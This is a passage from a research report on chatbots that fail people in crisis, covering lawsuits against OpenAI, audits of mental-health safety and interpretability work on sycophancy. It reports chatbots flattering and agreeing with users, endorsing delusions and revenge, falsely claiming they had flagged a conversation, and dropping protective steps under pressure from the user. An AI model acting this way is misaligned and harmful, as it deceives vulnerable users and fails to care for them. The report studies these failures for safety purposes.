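The study gives the rate of encouraging violence as one third in one passage and 17% in another. The 17% may be a slip, because it nearly matches the rate of discouraging violence. Two researchers checked the user messages by hand and rejected 51 of the 133 that Gemini had labelled as violent. They did not check every reply by hand, and a few heavy users could account for many of the messages.

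Chatbots acknowledged users' feelings about as often in conversations about violence as in those about self-harm, but they discouraged violence far less often. A general inability to notice distress would not produce that pattern. Developers may have trained their models more heavily to respond to suicide, which would give them a routine for self-harm but not for violence. A stable disposition to protect the user should have led them to discourage both, since attacking someone would also be disastrous for the user.

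Misreading could also explain some of the difference. One user believed that an AI company had killed his AI girlfriend, and he threatened its staff. The chatbot suggested that he first try to bring her back, and endorsed revenge if that failed. A model that mistook the threat for part of a story might have replied the same way.

None of these rates measures how often chatbots fail in general. The researchers excluded logs with no sign of delusion, and a person whose chatbot had talked them out of a false belief had no reason to volunteer. GPT-4o accounted for 81% of the chats and GPT-5 for 11.8%. Both models are now old, and the team had too little data to compare them.

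### Allan Brooks

Allan Brooks, a small-business owner from Toronto, helped the researchers find participants. He was 47 and had no history of mental illness when, over about three weeks and 300 hours of conversation, ChatGPT convinced him that he had discovered a powerful mathematical formula and that the world's technological infrastructure was in imminent danger.

In a psychiatric discussion of Brooks's case, Jutla, Onwuzulike and colleagues report that he repeatedly asked ChatGPT whether his discovery was real and that it reassured him more than fifty times. His case therefore doesn't fit well with the idea that models can recognize a delusion when asked but fail to notice one unprompted. But he asked in the same conversation that had built up the belief, and he probably hoped for a yes. ChatGPT could have misread the whole exchange or given him the answer he wanted.

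He escaped with help from Google's Gemini, the second chatbot in the episode described earlier. Gemini rejected his claims in a fresh conversation but accepted them when journalists tested it in the longer exchange. The earlier messages therefore seem to have stopped it from using an ability it had. But this was a small test of one conversation, and chatbots can give different answers to the same message.

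Futurism reports that Steven Adler, who had worked at OpenAI for four years and led safety research there, read more than a million words of the transcripts with Brooks's permission. According to Nolan (2025) in Fortune's Chinese edition, Adler found that ChatGPT had repeatedly and falsely told Brooks that it had flagged their conversation to OpenAI. In the transcripts, these messages look like good evidence of functional concern, because alerting someone is a protective step that could lose the chatbot the user's approval.

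Adler also ran the transcripts through classifiers, programs that label messages automatically, which OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab had developed to study users' emotional wellbeing. One measure flagged more than 85% of ChatGPT's replies in a sample of 200 messages, according to a second-hand account in All Global News' *ChatGPT Delusions*. The result shows that software OpenAI had helped build could detect the problem, but Adler ran these tools, which anyone could download, after the fact, so it is not evidence that anybody at OpenAI received a warning while Brooks was still talking to ChatGPT.

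### The model, the product and the company

The four explanations mostly concern the model, the trained network that writes the reply. But users talk to a product, which also has a system prompt, stored memories, sometimes classifiers that monitor the conversation, and rules for responding when a classifier detects danger. The company's staff decide what goes into the product, when to release it and what to do about an alarming account.

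Functional concern can be missing from the product or the company as well as from the model. A product lacks it if one part detects danger but no other part responds. A company lacks concern if its staff know the product endangers people but do too little about it.

A product might keep a user safe even if its model misses every warning sign, by passing risky conversations to a trained person. If a classifier detects danger and nothing follows, the product or the company is responsible for the failure to respond, even if the model missed the danger. But the classifier is a separate system, so its output doesn't show whether the model also detected the danger.

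### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August. The *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* (2025) alleges that ChatGPT validated his suicidal thinking, gave him information about methods and urged him to keep his intentions from his family.

The complaint also alleges that OpenAI's moderation system, which scores messages for harmful content, flagged 377 messages for self-harm, 181 of them with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%. The flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April 2025. ChatGPT's memory had recorded that Raine was 16, yet no system ever stopped a conversation. According to the complaint, OpenAI already had the means to do so, because ChatGPT refuses requests for copyrighted text.

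If these flags appeared while Raine was alive, they are strong evidence of a failure in the product or the company, but the complaint leaves their timing unclear. It says that OpenAI's systems tracked the crisis "in real-time", but it gives some results as scores from the company's Moderation API, a tool that OpenAI also offers to outside developers. The family's lawyers could have run the messages through that tool after his death. In that case, the scores would show that OpenAI had a suitable detection tool but had not set it up to trigger any response, which is a different failing from ignoring warnings it received at the time.

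The classifier was also unreliable. According to the complaint itself, it scored the last photograph Raine sent at 0% for self-harm risk, though the photograph showed preparations for suicide. A system that judged each item separately could make this mistake even after months of warnings.

Stopping the conversation might not have been the caring response. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals* points out that talking about suicidal thoughts can help people, and a chatbot that stopped responding could have left Raine more isolated. If nobody reviewed the conversations, that is the stronger criticism, because a human reviewer could have looked for a safer way to help.

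Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that OpenAI, in its November 2025 answer, called the death a tragedy but denied that ChatGPT had caused it. The company said that ChatGPT had directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times and that he had described having suicidal thoughts for years before he used it. OpenAI also said he told ChatGPT that he had repeatedly reached out to people in his life, according to MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025). The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide* reports that OpenAI also argued he had broken its terms of use and disguised his intentions to get around the safeguards.

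These defences imply different things about the model. If it referred Raine to help more than 100 times, it often detected the danger, or at least certain words often triggered a crisis routine. If he disguised his intentions, it sometimes misread him. Both could be true of different messages. But the complaint quotes ChatGPT telling Raine, in their last exchange, that it knew what he was asking, and referring to a plan he had mentioned before. If the quotations are accurate, misreading is a poor explanation for that reply, although a model can produce the words "I understand" without having treated anything as a danger.

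Both sides also cite totals that prove less than they seem to. According to the complaint, ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times, six times as often as Raine did, but every referral to a crisis line could add to that number. OpenAI's count of referrals doesn't show whether they came at the most dangerous moments, or what else ChatGPT wrote in the same replies. Lawyers chose the passages in the complaint, and OpenAI says a full reading of the chat history supports its account.

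### Other lawsuits

Another case is closer to the invented exchange about the poisoned pills. According to police, Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself at their home in Connecticut in August 2025. Her estate sued OpenAI and its partner Microsoft that December, alleging that ChatGPT "validated a user's paranoid delusions about his own mother" (quoted in Fortune, 2025).

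Soelberg's own estate sued separately in federal court later that month. OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the suit because of the parallel state case. Judge Richard Seeborg refused in April 2026, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. He found "substantial doubt" that the state case would resolve the federal one, as quoted in Law360's *Emily Lyons v. OpenAi Foundation et al* (2025). He ruled on procedure and made no finding about what ChatGPT did.

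Proof from the logs that ChatGPT affirmed Soelberg's delusions would not favor any of the four explanations, because all four predict it. It would be more useful to know how ChatGPT replied when he gave it a reason to worry about his mother's safety, and whether any other OpenAI system had raised a warning.

Seven suits over a February 2026 school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, are more directly about OpenAI. Michigan Public (2026) reports that the families allege the company had flagged the shooter's account for "gun violence activity and planning" and did not tell the authorities. If so, OpenAI can't attribute its silence to a failure to detect the risk. It might still defend its threshold for reporting, since reporting every flagged account would send police to many harmless people. The families separately allege that ChatGPT failed to challenge the shooter, which is a claim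 about the chatbot's replies.

The parties to a lawsuit often dispute what a company knew and when. In April 2026, a woman sued OpenAI because she feared that her former boyfriend would use ChatGPT to plan violence against her. OpenAI said it had suspended his account when it first learned of the situation, but her lawyer accused it of refusing to act for months. The judge kept the account blocked and ordered OpenAI to give her lawyers the chat logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*.

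### Where the cases stand

In early 2026, a San Francisco judge grouped 13 state lawsuits, including those over the deaths of Raine and Adams, so they could share evidence-gathering and legal rulings, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). The court's order in *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) also lists a suit by Brooks. In August, Judge Ethan Schulman approved the plaintiffs' lead lawyers, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). The group had grown to 33 suits by 1 December, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). No court appears to have decided yet whether OpenAI is liable for any of these deaths.

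A central dispute is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. OpenAI says it is a service, which would protect it from the stricter rules of product liability. Settling this dispute would not explain why the model gave a bad reply. A jury could find ChatGPT defective whether the model had missed the danger or had seen it and agreed anyway. A negligence claim would focus on whether the company took reasonable care, so the evidence would be more about the people who built and released ChatGPT than about the model.

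Eight state attorneys general filed their own suits in October 2026. According to Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, the main charge is that OpenAI made unfounded claims about safety. The states also treat sycophancy as evidence that the company was trying to manipulate users and make them dependent. In its account of the GPT-4o update, OpenAI described sycophancy as an accident of training. The same flattering reply is consistent with both explanations, so deciding between them would take evidence of what people at the company knew and intended.

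### What would have happened otherwise

It is also hard to tell how much a chatbot contributed to someone's illness. *You're Not Crazy*, a clinical case report, describes a woman whose delusions cleared up with treatment in hospital. After she went home, her psychiatrist stopped her antipsychotic and restarted an antidepressant and a stimulant. She also went back to ChatGPT, which had switched to GPT-5, and found it "much harder to manipulate". She relapsed anyway, after a period of poor sleep. *You're Not Crazy* can't separate the effects of the new model from those of the medication changes, the lost sleep and the illness itself.

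A chat log alone doesn't show why a chatbot gave a bad reply. It contains only one reply to each message, not what the same model would have written without its stored memories, under another system prompt or after assessing the danger first. Researchers can replay a conversation up to a chosen message and have a model write the next reply, but they can't replay the rest faithfully because the user's later messages responded to what the original chatbot had said.

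Logs also leave out much of the product's internal data, such as the system prompt and any classifier scores. Companies hold those records and choose what to publish. Adler, quoted by Santa Clara University, warns that they tend to release findings that make them look good. The lawsuits could force companies to make some of these records public. In Raine's case, the most useful records would show whether the 377 flags appeared at the time, whether anything in ChatGPT was designed to respond to them, and whether anyone at OpenAI saw them.

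## Whether chatbots recognise the danger when they fail

A chat log records what a chatbot wrote but not what it had noticed about the user. Three audits published in 2026 measure the two separately, so they can distinguish missing a danger from noticing it and not acting. One team asked models about the user during the conversation, another checked whether the reply acknowledged the danger, and the third read the reasoning some models write before they answer.

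### Asking the model about the user

Aquilina and colleagues built 30 invented users from 40 published cases of delusions that chatbots had reinforced. A language model played each user for 16 messages, which began with small talk, grew more distressed, and hinted at suicide, self-harm or violence in the last four. Each user had one version with a delusion and one without, and both used the same small talk and instructions about distress. Testing six chatbots with three speeds of escalation and several ways of prompting produced 4,200 conversations. Another model scored the replies, and its safety scores agreed well with human raters' (0.72 to 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement).

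In the last four messages, words associated with suicide were slightly more common in the delusional versions, so the deluded users did not give weaker hints.

As described earlier, the models rated distress as moderate about equally often in both versions, but some of them steered deluded users towards help far less. The ratings are weaker evidence of recognition than they seem. "Moderate" was the top of a three-point scale, and it covered everyone from a person who couldn't concentrate at work to a person planning suicide. A model that responded only to the insomnia would have given the right rating. The question was also about distress, but the difference between the two versions was the delusion.

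In another condition, the researchers asked four downloadable models whether the user held a delusional belief. The answers varied much more:

| Model | Replies steering user to help, distress only | Replies steering user to help, with delusion | Delusional messages missed when asked | Other messages wrongly flagged as delusional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B | 42% | 12% | 80% | 1% |
| Qwen3-30B | 29% | 6% | 21% | 3% |
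| Llama-3.1-8B | 59% | 49% | 9% | 62% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 63% | 71% | 16% | 11% |

The first two columns cover replies to the last four messages. Their figures for OLMo-3-7B are lower than the 66% and 22% given earlier because those figures counted conversations with at least one such reply.

OLMo-3-7B and Qwen3-30B both nearly stopped steering deluded users towards help, but probably for different reasons. When asked to identify delusional messages, OLMo-3-7B missed four in five, even though the question listed and defined the three kinds of delusion in the study. Missing competence explains its failures well. Qwen3-30B identified 79% of the delusional messages with few false alarms, so its failures look more like weak concern or trained agreement, unless it detects delusions only when asked. Averaging the two models' results would hide this difference.

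Llama-3.1-8B caught nearly every delusion because it flagged most messages, delusional or not. In one conversation, it flagged a woman as delusional because she wanted to try sage and lavender oil for her sick mother. It replied with questions about her belief when she mainly needed comfort.

Llama-3.3-70B steered deluded users towards help more often than it did other distressed users, yet 41% of its replies to the deluded users endorsed the delusion to some degree. A model can therefore steer a user towards help and affirm the user's delusion in the same conversation. The 41% includes replies that carried on without addressing the delusion. First aid guidelines tell helpers neither to confirm nor to deny a delusion, so some of these replies may have been closer to good practice, though they were counted as endorsements.

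GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, the two models that rarely endorsed delusions, steered users towards help in at least 97% of replies to the last four messages, with or without a delusion. They failed too rarely to test whether they recognised the danger when they failed. This audit's evidence of a gap therefore comes from the downloadable models, which are now old and mostly small. The researchers also switched off the models' reasoning, and leaving it on might have helped them notice more.

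### Accepting the premise and validating the feeling

Aquilina and colleagues also tried to separate validating a user's feelings from accepting the user's premises, two habits that often appear together. They had GPT-5.4 label 1,200 replies from 50 matched pairs of conversations. For each reply in the dangerous final stage, they counted how many replies in a row had shown each habit.

Longer runs of emotional validation went with fewer attempts to steer the user towards help, with a correlation of roughly −0.33 both with and without the delusion. The effect of accepting the user's premises, however, depended on the delusion. After at least four replies in a row that accepted them, models steered the user towards help 24% of the time in delusional conversations and 60% of the time in the others.

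This pattern makes sense. Accepting the premise that a user's marriage has ended does no harm and may lead naturally to suggesting a counsellor, but accepting that God has given the user a mission that doctors want to stop removes the reason to suggest one.

However, the correlations combine six very different models. GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 rarely endorsed delusions and nearly always steered users towards help, while Qwen3-30B did the opposite. Pooling their results would produce a negative correlation in the delusional conversations even if no reply had influenced a later one. To show that acceptance builds up and blocks the protective step, researchers would need to find the correlation within each model, or rewrite the earlier replies and see whether the last reply changes.

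Warmth could still be part of the cause. When the downloadable models validated a deluded user's feelings, 73% to 81% of those replies also endorsed the delusion or let something harmful pass, compared with 28% to 38% in the distress-only conversations. The rate stayed below 5% in both kinds of conversation for GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, so a chatbot can validate feelings without validating beliefs. GPT-5.5 did this while being less dismissive than Claude Haiku 4.5, though human raters agreed only loosely on how to score dismissiveness.

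### Telling the model what it is facing

If a model fails because it hasn't noticed something, pointing it out should help. Aquilina and colleagues had the four downloadable models do some work before each reply, then added the result to the system prompt. They also tried a fixed instruction to take care with vulnerable users. The last column gives a score from 0, for a reply that challenged the delusion, to 2, for one that agreed with it.

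| What happened before the reply | Steered user to help, distress only | Steered user to help, with delusion | Endorsement of the delusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 47% | 36% | 0.88 |
| Model assessed distress | 58% | 38% | 0.83 |
| Model assessed distress and wrote advice | 58% | 43% | 0.75 |
| Model assessed delusion | 47% | 39% | 0.66 |
| Model assessed delusion and wrote advice | 58% | 45% | 0.60 |
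| Model wrote advice only | 46% | 34% | 0.88 |
| Model summarised the conversation | 41% | 28% | 0.94 |
| Fixed safety instruction | 53% | 40% | 0.75 |

Assessing distress helped users without delusions but did little for those with them. In the researchers' statistical model, it multiplied the odds of a more harmful reply by 0.36 when there was no delusion. When there was a delusion, that multiplier rose by a factor of 2.69 to about 0.97, so the benefit almost vanished. The abstract says that assessing distress "backfires" under a delusion, but this overstates the result, since all three average safety scores improved slightly.

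A model that answers a direct question correctly may not use that answer when it writes to the user. This trial partly addresses that worry, because the answer was in the system prompt while the model wrote its reply. In one conversation, a widowed retired teacher had given up treatment for an illness and no longer wanted to live. Qwen3-30B's assessment recorded her intention to die and gave the highest distress rating available, but its reply praised her courage and offered no help. She had no delusion that could have disguised the danger.

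In the delusional conversations, though, the assessment often left out the most important fact, the delusion itself. When models assessed distress and wrote themselves advice, only 3.7% of that advice mentioned anything to do with delusion. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, recognised that a student was in distress but did not understand his situation. He had stopped eating and thought that only the chatbot was real. The model wrote itself sensible general advice, then followed the part about validating his emotions by endorsing his attachment to the chatbot.

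Assessing the delusion and writing advice worked best. It was the only approach that significantly reduced endorsement in the delusional conversations. When a different model judged the replies, this approach also significantly increased attempts to steer deluded users towards help, but the rate of such attempts reached only 45%, slightly below the same models' unassisted rate for ordinary distressed users.

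Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues (2026), in *Risk and Refusal*, tested the effect of telling models about the danger separately from the effect of telling them how to respond. They gave eight models real social media posts about suicide or self-harm. The prompts added a label describing what the post expressed, a protocol that clinicians had helped write, both, or neither. The label made models more likely to engage, but it didn't reliably make their replies safer and sometimes made them riskier. The protocol consistently made replies safer.

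A model that had only missed the danger should have benefited from the label, although many labels named themes such as loneliness without plainly stating the risk. The protocol also told models to do much of what the scoring rewarded. Still, the models were able and willing to follow it, so many of them probably lacked a good routine for responding. Needing a script doesn't show a lack of concern, because caring people often need one too. Mental health first aid guidelines exist because worried friends and relatives don't know what to say.

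A similar gap can appear between a model's internal activity and its answers. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) reports that a simple classifier could detect medical hazards from one model's internal activity almost perfectly, but the model's answers flagged only 45.1% of them.

### Looking for recognition in the reply

In *DistressBench*, Rein, Oathout and colleagues (2026) measured recognition of danger without asking the model about it. The team, from the data company Scale AI, had clinicians and crisis counsellors write the user's side of 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm. Most conversations have one or three user messages. Each has its own checklist of what a good reply should do, with items weighted from 1 to 20. A language model drafted most of the checklists, then clinicians reworded 88.5% of the drafted items and added many more. Three other models marked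 the final reply from each of 25 chatbots against the checklist.

The recognition-action gap in this audit is the probability

*G* = *P*(the reply misses at least one item about getting help | the reply meets every item about recognising the crisis)

The models met every recognition item in 36,337 conversations but missed a help item in 12,824 (35.3%) of these. This gap ranged from 15.9% for Muse Spark 1.2, the Meta model with the highest overall score, to 69.6% for the worst model. When clinicians marked a smaller set of replies by hand, the gap was similar, at 38.0%. Longer replies tended to score better overall, but the gap was almost as large for the longest replies as for the shortest.

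The definition is so strict that a reply urging the user to call a friend would fall into the gap if the clinician had also asked for a particular crisis line. Rein and colleagues read 200 of these conversations and found that 94.5% included some suggestion to seek human help, and 82.0% included one in the final reply. If these rates hold across the whole gap, models never suggested human help in about 2% of the conversations where they recognised the crisis, and left it out of the final reply in about 6%. Most of the 35.3% is therefore incomplete help rather than indifference to an obvious emergency.

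The gap also doesn't measure affirmation. The typical model met 94.5% of the items about avoiding harmful content, so these replies were usually harmless but missing something. Only 36 of the 718 conversations concerned psychosis. A companion set of 20 conversations is more relevant to affirmation. Trained testers talked to one model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, for about 40 exchanges while trying to make it fail. It responded sycophantically to a crisis in 15 of the conversations and reinforced delusions or psychosis in 10. They show that a determined tester can get such replies, but not how often ordinary users do.

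A reply is imperfect evidence of whether a model recognised the danger, because the model may notice a danger and act on it without mentioning it, or write a concerned opening sentence out of habit. The clinicians gave matching verdicts on only 75.1% of recognition items, largely because some wanted the recognition stated in the reply and others accepted a reply that acted on it. The measure is still informative at the extremes. Llama 4 Maverick met only 20.2% of the recognition items, against 82.5% for the typical model, so many of its failures probably began with missing the crisis.

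Some failures may not have come from the model. Claude Fable 5 returned an empty final reply in 7.5% of attempts, probably because of an automatic filter. This happened in 34.2% of conversations where the user became increasingly agitated, but in only 0.8% of those about planning suicide. Rein and colleagues couldn't tell whether the filter belonged to Anthropic or to the service they used to access the model. Either way, an empty reply doesn't show whether the model had recognised the danger.

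Another study, by Bentley and colleagues, found much the same imbalance using different conversations and scoring. According to Rein and colleagues, the ten models it tested did best at detecting suicide risk, but none scored above 30 out of 100 for guiding the user to human care.

### Asking models which reply is better

A model may leave a checklist item out of a reply because it couldn't supply it or because it judged that the item didn't belong there. To tell these apart, Rein and colleagues paired each reply that had failed an item with a clinician-edited reply that met it. They showed both to the model that had written the failed reply, without saying where either came from, and asked which was the better message to send. Separately, they showed the model the checklist item and asked which reply met it.

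The researchers weighted each failure by the importance the clinician had given the item. They excluded Llama 4 Maverick because it couldn't reliably distinguish a deliberately poor reply from a good one. For the other 21 models, the results were:

| What the model did | Share of the weight lost |
|---|---|
| Identified the reply that met the item, but did not prefer it | 85.0% |
| Preferred the reply that met the item | 11.0% |
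| Could not tell which reply met the item | 4.1% |

The small figure in the last row is evidence against one version of missing competence, in which models can't tell a reply with the protective step from one without it. It doesn't show that the models had noticed the danger when they first replied, because the clinician's reply might have pointed out a danger they had missed. On the recognition items, models still chose not to prefer the clinician's reply for 79.2% of the weight lost.

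The results also fit poorly with the claim that "The AI Knows Better". A model that knew better but didn't care might fail to write a reply like the clinician's, but it should still recognise that reply as better. The 11.0% fit this description, but in the much larger group, the model apparently judged its own reply to be at least as good. When the missing item was a step towards help, models explicitly defended leaving it out in 39.4% of their explanations.

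A plausible explanation is that training a model to write a certain kind of reply also teaches it to prefer that kind. But the 85.0% does not show that models rejected the missing step itself, because the two replies differed in many other ways. When the researchers replaced the clinician's reply with another model's reply that met the same item, preference for the alternative rose from 10.4% to 34.0%. Style therefore explains part of the result, and the researchers treat the 85.0% as an upper limit. They also leave open whether the models or the clinicians were right about what would help.

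In another test, the researchers took 300 conversations where the model had preferred the clinician's reply and identified what its own reply was missing. They gave the model its own explanation and asked it to write a new reply. The new reply supplied what was missing only 53.2% of the time, so even a model that can identify what is wrong with a reply may not be able to fix it.

### Reading the model's working

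*SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested newer chatbots, including Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon, in conversations with simulated teenagers. Clinicians wrote 106 scenarios, which the team expanded into 983 versions. A language model played the teenager for up to 20 exchanges with each of 18 chatbot configurations, producing 32,555 conversations. Another model scored the conversations on 22 criteria, such as responding to indirect signs of suicide risk and not diagnosing the user.

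Nine of the chatbots save the reasoning they write before replying. Claude Sonnet 5 read this reasoning and judged whether the chatbot had noticed the danger and planned what to do. Replies failed the criterion 66% of the time when the chatbot missed the danger in its reasoning, 58% when it noticed the danger but left out at least one necessary step, and 14% when it noticed the danger and planned every necessary step.

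So noticing the danger helped little without a plan. Mock and colleagues caution that the dangers models notice may also be easier to handle, which would make noticing and planning look more helpful than they are. It is harder to explain the 14% by a failure to recognise the danger, because those models had noticed it, planned the right steps and still failed.

The reasoning also shows that a model can repeat a fact without recognising the risk. Clinicians had marked details in each scenario that should worry a listener. When one of these details appeared in the teenager's first message, the reasoning treated it as a safety concern 69% of the time, mentioned it without connecting it to any risk 30% of the time, and left it out 1% of the time. The invented reply could come from noticing a detail but missing why it matters.

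Once the teenager had fully revealed a worrying detail they had first held back, the chatbots' reasoning treated it as a safety concern 89% of the time, compared with 79% after a partial disclosure. We would expect this difference if chatbots sometimes fail because they don't recognise the danger. Extra reasoning also seems to help, as Muse Spark 1.3 failed 33.5% of the criteria about acute danger with minimal reasoning and 25.6% at its highest reasoning setting. The model may have noticed more, planned better, or both, but these totals don't show which.

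Saved reasoning may leave out something the model noticed, and it may not reflect how the model chose its reply. None of the nine chatbots came from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, and one language model judged all of the reasoning. The figures are best read as rough estimates.

### When the teenager refuses help

In 6% of cases, the model identified the danger in its reasoning but decided to skip or delay a necessary step, and 68% of those replies failed. The reason it gave was almost always that the teenager had refused help. In one conversation, Grok 4.7 noted that a teenager was still thinking about self-harm and then decided not to ask about it.

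This is the closest any of the audits comes to showing a model that recognises a danger and chooses not to act. But a model that stops suggesting a counsellor after a firm no need not be indifferent; it might be trying to respect the user. First aid guidelines recommend encouraging professional help without pressure, and a teenager who feels pushed may stop talking.

A model can extend that refusal too far. A teenager who doesn't want to call anyone has not refused to say whether they are safe tonight. In one of Aquilina and colleagues' conversations, a user refused to contact anyone because she didn't want people to fix her. GPT-5.5 accepted this but suggested that she tell a crisis line she wanted company, not advice. A model that drops the whole subject may therefore be applying a reasonable principle badly, or using it as an excuse to avoid an unwelcome topic.

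Mock and colleagues tested how chatbots respond when a teenager refuses outside help. They ran a conversation until the chatbot suggested such help, then continued it in two versions, one in which the teenager accepted and one in which they declined. Declining raised the rate at which chatbots failed the criterion on emotional dependence by 17.6 percentage points. Failure rates also rose when a teenager pushed back against a limit the chatbot had set, by 11.9 points for help with substance misuse and 11.8 points for diagnosing mental health conditions.

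In one example, a 16-year-old asked whether nightmares about an aunt who used to hit them meant that they had PTSD. Claude Sonnet 5.5 answered that it couldn't diagnose anyone and that nightmares alone weren't enough to show PTSD. The teenager kept asking and complained that it was sending them away. Eventually, Claude said that PTSD was likely, though it had learned almost nothing new that would support a diagnosis.

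A failure to recognise the danger doesn't explain these changes well, because both copies were identical up to the teenager's response, and the chatbot had already offered help or set a limit by then. Agreement under pressure explains them better. The results also fit missing concern, because functional concern should have held up better under pressure.

### What a better system prompt changed

Mock and colleagues ran every scenario with and without an added system prompt designed for teenagers. The prompt gave the user's age range and told the chatbot to put safety first, encourage support from trusted people, avoid emotional dependence and refuse harmful requests. It reduced the overall failure rate from 43.3% to 24.9%, and all 18 configurations improved. A criterion counted as failed if the chatbot failed it in any version of a scenario, so the failure rate for a single conversation would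 be lower.

The prompt worked much better for some problems than for others. It cut failures on emotional dependence from 54% to 15% and on romantic or sexual boundaries from 26% to 5%. It also reduced the effect of declining help on emotional dependence from 17.6 points to 1.6. But chatbots still failed to respond properly to indirect signs of suicide risk in 52% of the cases where these came up, and to recent self-harm in about 75%.

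The models could evidently avoid emotional dependence and romantic role-play when the prompt explicitly discouraged them. The prompt included no similar instruction to spot indirect warning signs. The unchanged 52% is therefore consistent with the models failing to recognise those signs, as are the earlier results for scattered remarks. The figure is weaker evidence that models can't learn to notice such signs, since they weren't told to look.

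Clinicians who scored 30 conversations agreed only moderately (0.55, where 1 is perfect), partly because they differed over how actively a chatbot should ask about risks the teenager hadn't raised. Whether some responses to indirect risk count as failures may therefore depend on which clinicians set the standard.

### Comparing the results with the predictions

The audits tested some of the changes in the table of predictions near the start of the report, though not always in the same form:

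| Result | Change it tests | What it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Models that assessed distress still rarely steered deluded users to help (Aquilina and colleagues) | Model assesses the danger first | Missing concern or trained agreement; also misreading, because the assessment left out the delusion |
| Assessing the delusion and writing advice reduced endorsement (Aquilina and colleagues) | Model assesses the danger first | Misreading, as part of the cause |
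| A label did not reliably help, but a protocol did (Goel and colleagues) | Danger stated outright, by the developer | Lack of skill in responding, more than missed danger |
| Reasoning treated more details as risks after full disclosure (Mock and colleagues) | User states the danger outright | Missed danger |
| A new prompt sharply reduced failures on emotional dependence (Mock and colleagues) | Developer changes the instructions | Training or instructions |
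| Refusals and pressure increased failures (Mock and colleagues) | Not in the original table | Trained agreement, missing concern or misapplied respect |
| Models did not prefer replies that met the items they had missed (Rein and colleagues) | Not in the original table | Standards learned in training; counts against "knows better" |

None of the audits presented the same facts in a fresh conversation, and none retrained a model without rewarding agreement. The new prompt for teenagers comes closest to removing the pressure to agree, but it added protective instructions and did not change the models' training.

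The emotional dependence result supports the training explanation less strongly when partial successes are counted. To meet this criterion fully, a chatbot had to avoid encouraging dependence and help to reduce it. With the new prompt, failures fell by 39 percentage points, but partly adequate responses rose from 42% to 67%, so fully adequate responses rose only from about 4% to about 18%. This resembles the prediction for missing concern, that the harmful behaviour may fade without a protective step reliably replacing it. It could equally mean that the models didn't know how to help a lonely teenager depend on them less, which is difficult for people too. A detailed protocol for that task would help to decide between these explanations, because a model that lacked only the skill should be able to follow it and keep following it when the teenager objects.

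## Evidence from inside the models

Auditors have to use a model's text to infer what it detected. Researchers who have the model's weights can also examine the numbers it computes while generating a reply. In principle, they could check whether a chatbot that praises a user for stopping their medication represented the danger while generating that reply.

### Probes and steering

A language model processes text in a series of layers. For every word or part of a word, each layer produces a long list of numbers, the model's activations, and passes it to the next layer. A probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains on these activations. To build one that detects false statements, the researcher runs many true and false statements through the model, records the activations *h*, and looks for numbers *c* and *b* that make

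*c* · *h* + *b*

positive for false statements and negative for true ones. The usual score is the chance that the probe ranks a random false statement above a random true one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

A high probe score shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it. For example, the activations of the model described earlier revealed medical hazards that its answers often missed. A probe may also learn something simpler than the researcher intended. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) reports that assigning each word in a passage a fixed list of numbers and averaging those lists is enough to decode which emotion the passage describes, even if the passage never names it. A probe for danger could similarly be responding to words such as "hospital" and "voices".

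Steering tests whether a pattern in the activations affects what the model writes. The researcher averages the activations from texts that have some feature, subtracts the average from texts that lack it, and adds the difference *v* while the model is writing:

*h*′ = *h* + *αv*

Here *α* sets the strength of the push, and a negative value reverses it. If the replies change, that direction in the activations can influence behaviour. Researchers can also disable parts of the model or copy activations from one conversation into another (patching).

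### Registering an error and agreeing anyway

In *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, Pandey (2026) asked whether a model that agrees with a user's mistake has missed it or has detected it and agreed anyway. The study covered twelve downloadable models from five companies, all now old, with 1.5 billion to 72 billion weights. In one task, the user proposed an answer to a trivia question and asked "Am I correct?" In another, the model had to say whether a statement was true or false.

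Pandey looked at attention heads, small components that carry information from earlier words to the current one. A model has hundreds or thousands of them, and Pandey ranked them for each task by how much their output differed between right and wrong answers. Between 40% and 87% of the top heads for one task were also top heads for the other, with a median of 67%. By chance, only about one head would have overlapped. Pandey also instructed seven models to lie, and their top heads for lying overlapped with those for sycophancy by 25% to 74%.

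In the smallest Google model, Gemma-2-2B, disabling the 13 shared heads raised the rate of agreement with wrong answers from 28% to 81%. Accuracy on the true-or-false task barely changed, from 69% to 70%. The heads therefore seem to carry a signal that something is wrong, which normally limits agreement but which the model doesn't need when it judges a statement directly.

Other models behaved differently. Qwen3-8B agreed with every wrong answer in the test, and disabling its shared heads lowered agreement by 61 percentage points. Its true-or-false accuracy stayed at 50%, the same as guessing, so this result can't show whether the model's knowledge was preserved. In Llama-3.1-70B, disabling 57 shared heads made no clear difference. Pandey suggests that large models have backup routes, and found that removing the whole sycophancy direction from this model's activations raised agreement by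 10.5 points.

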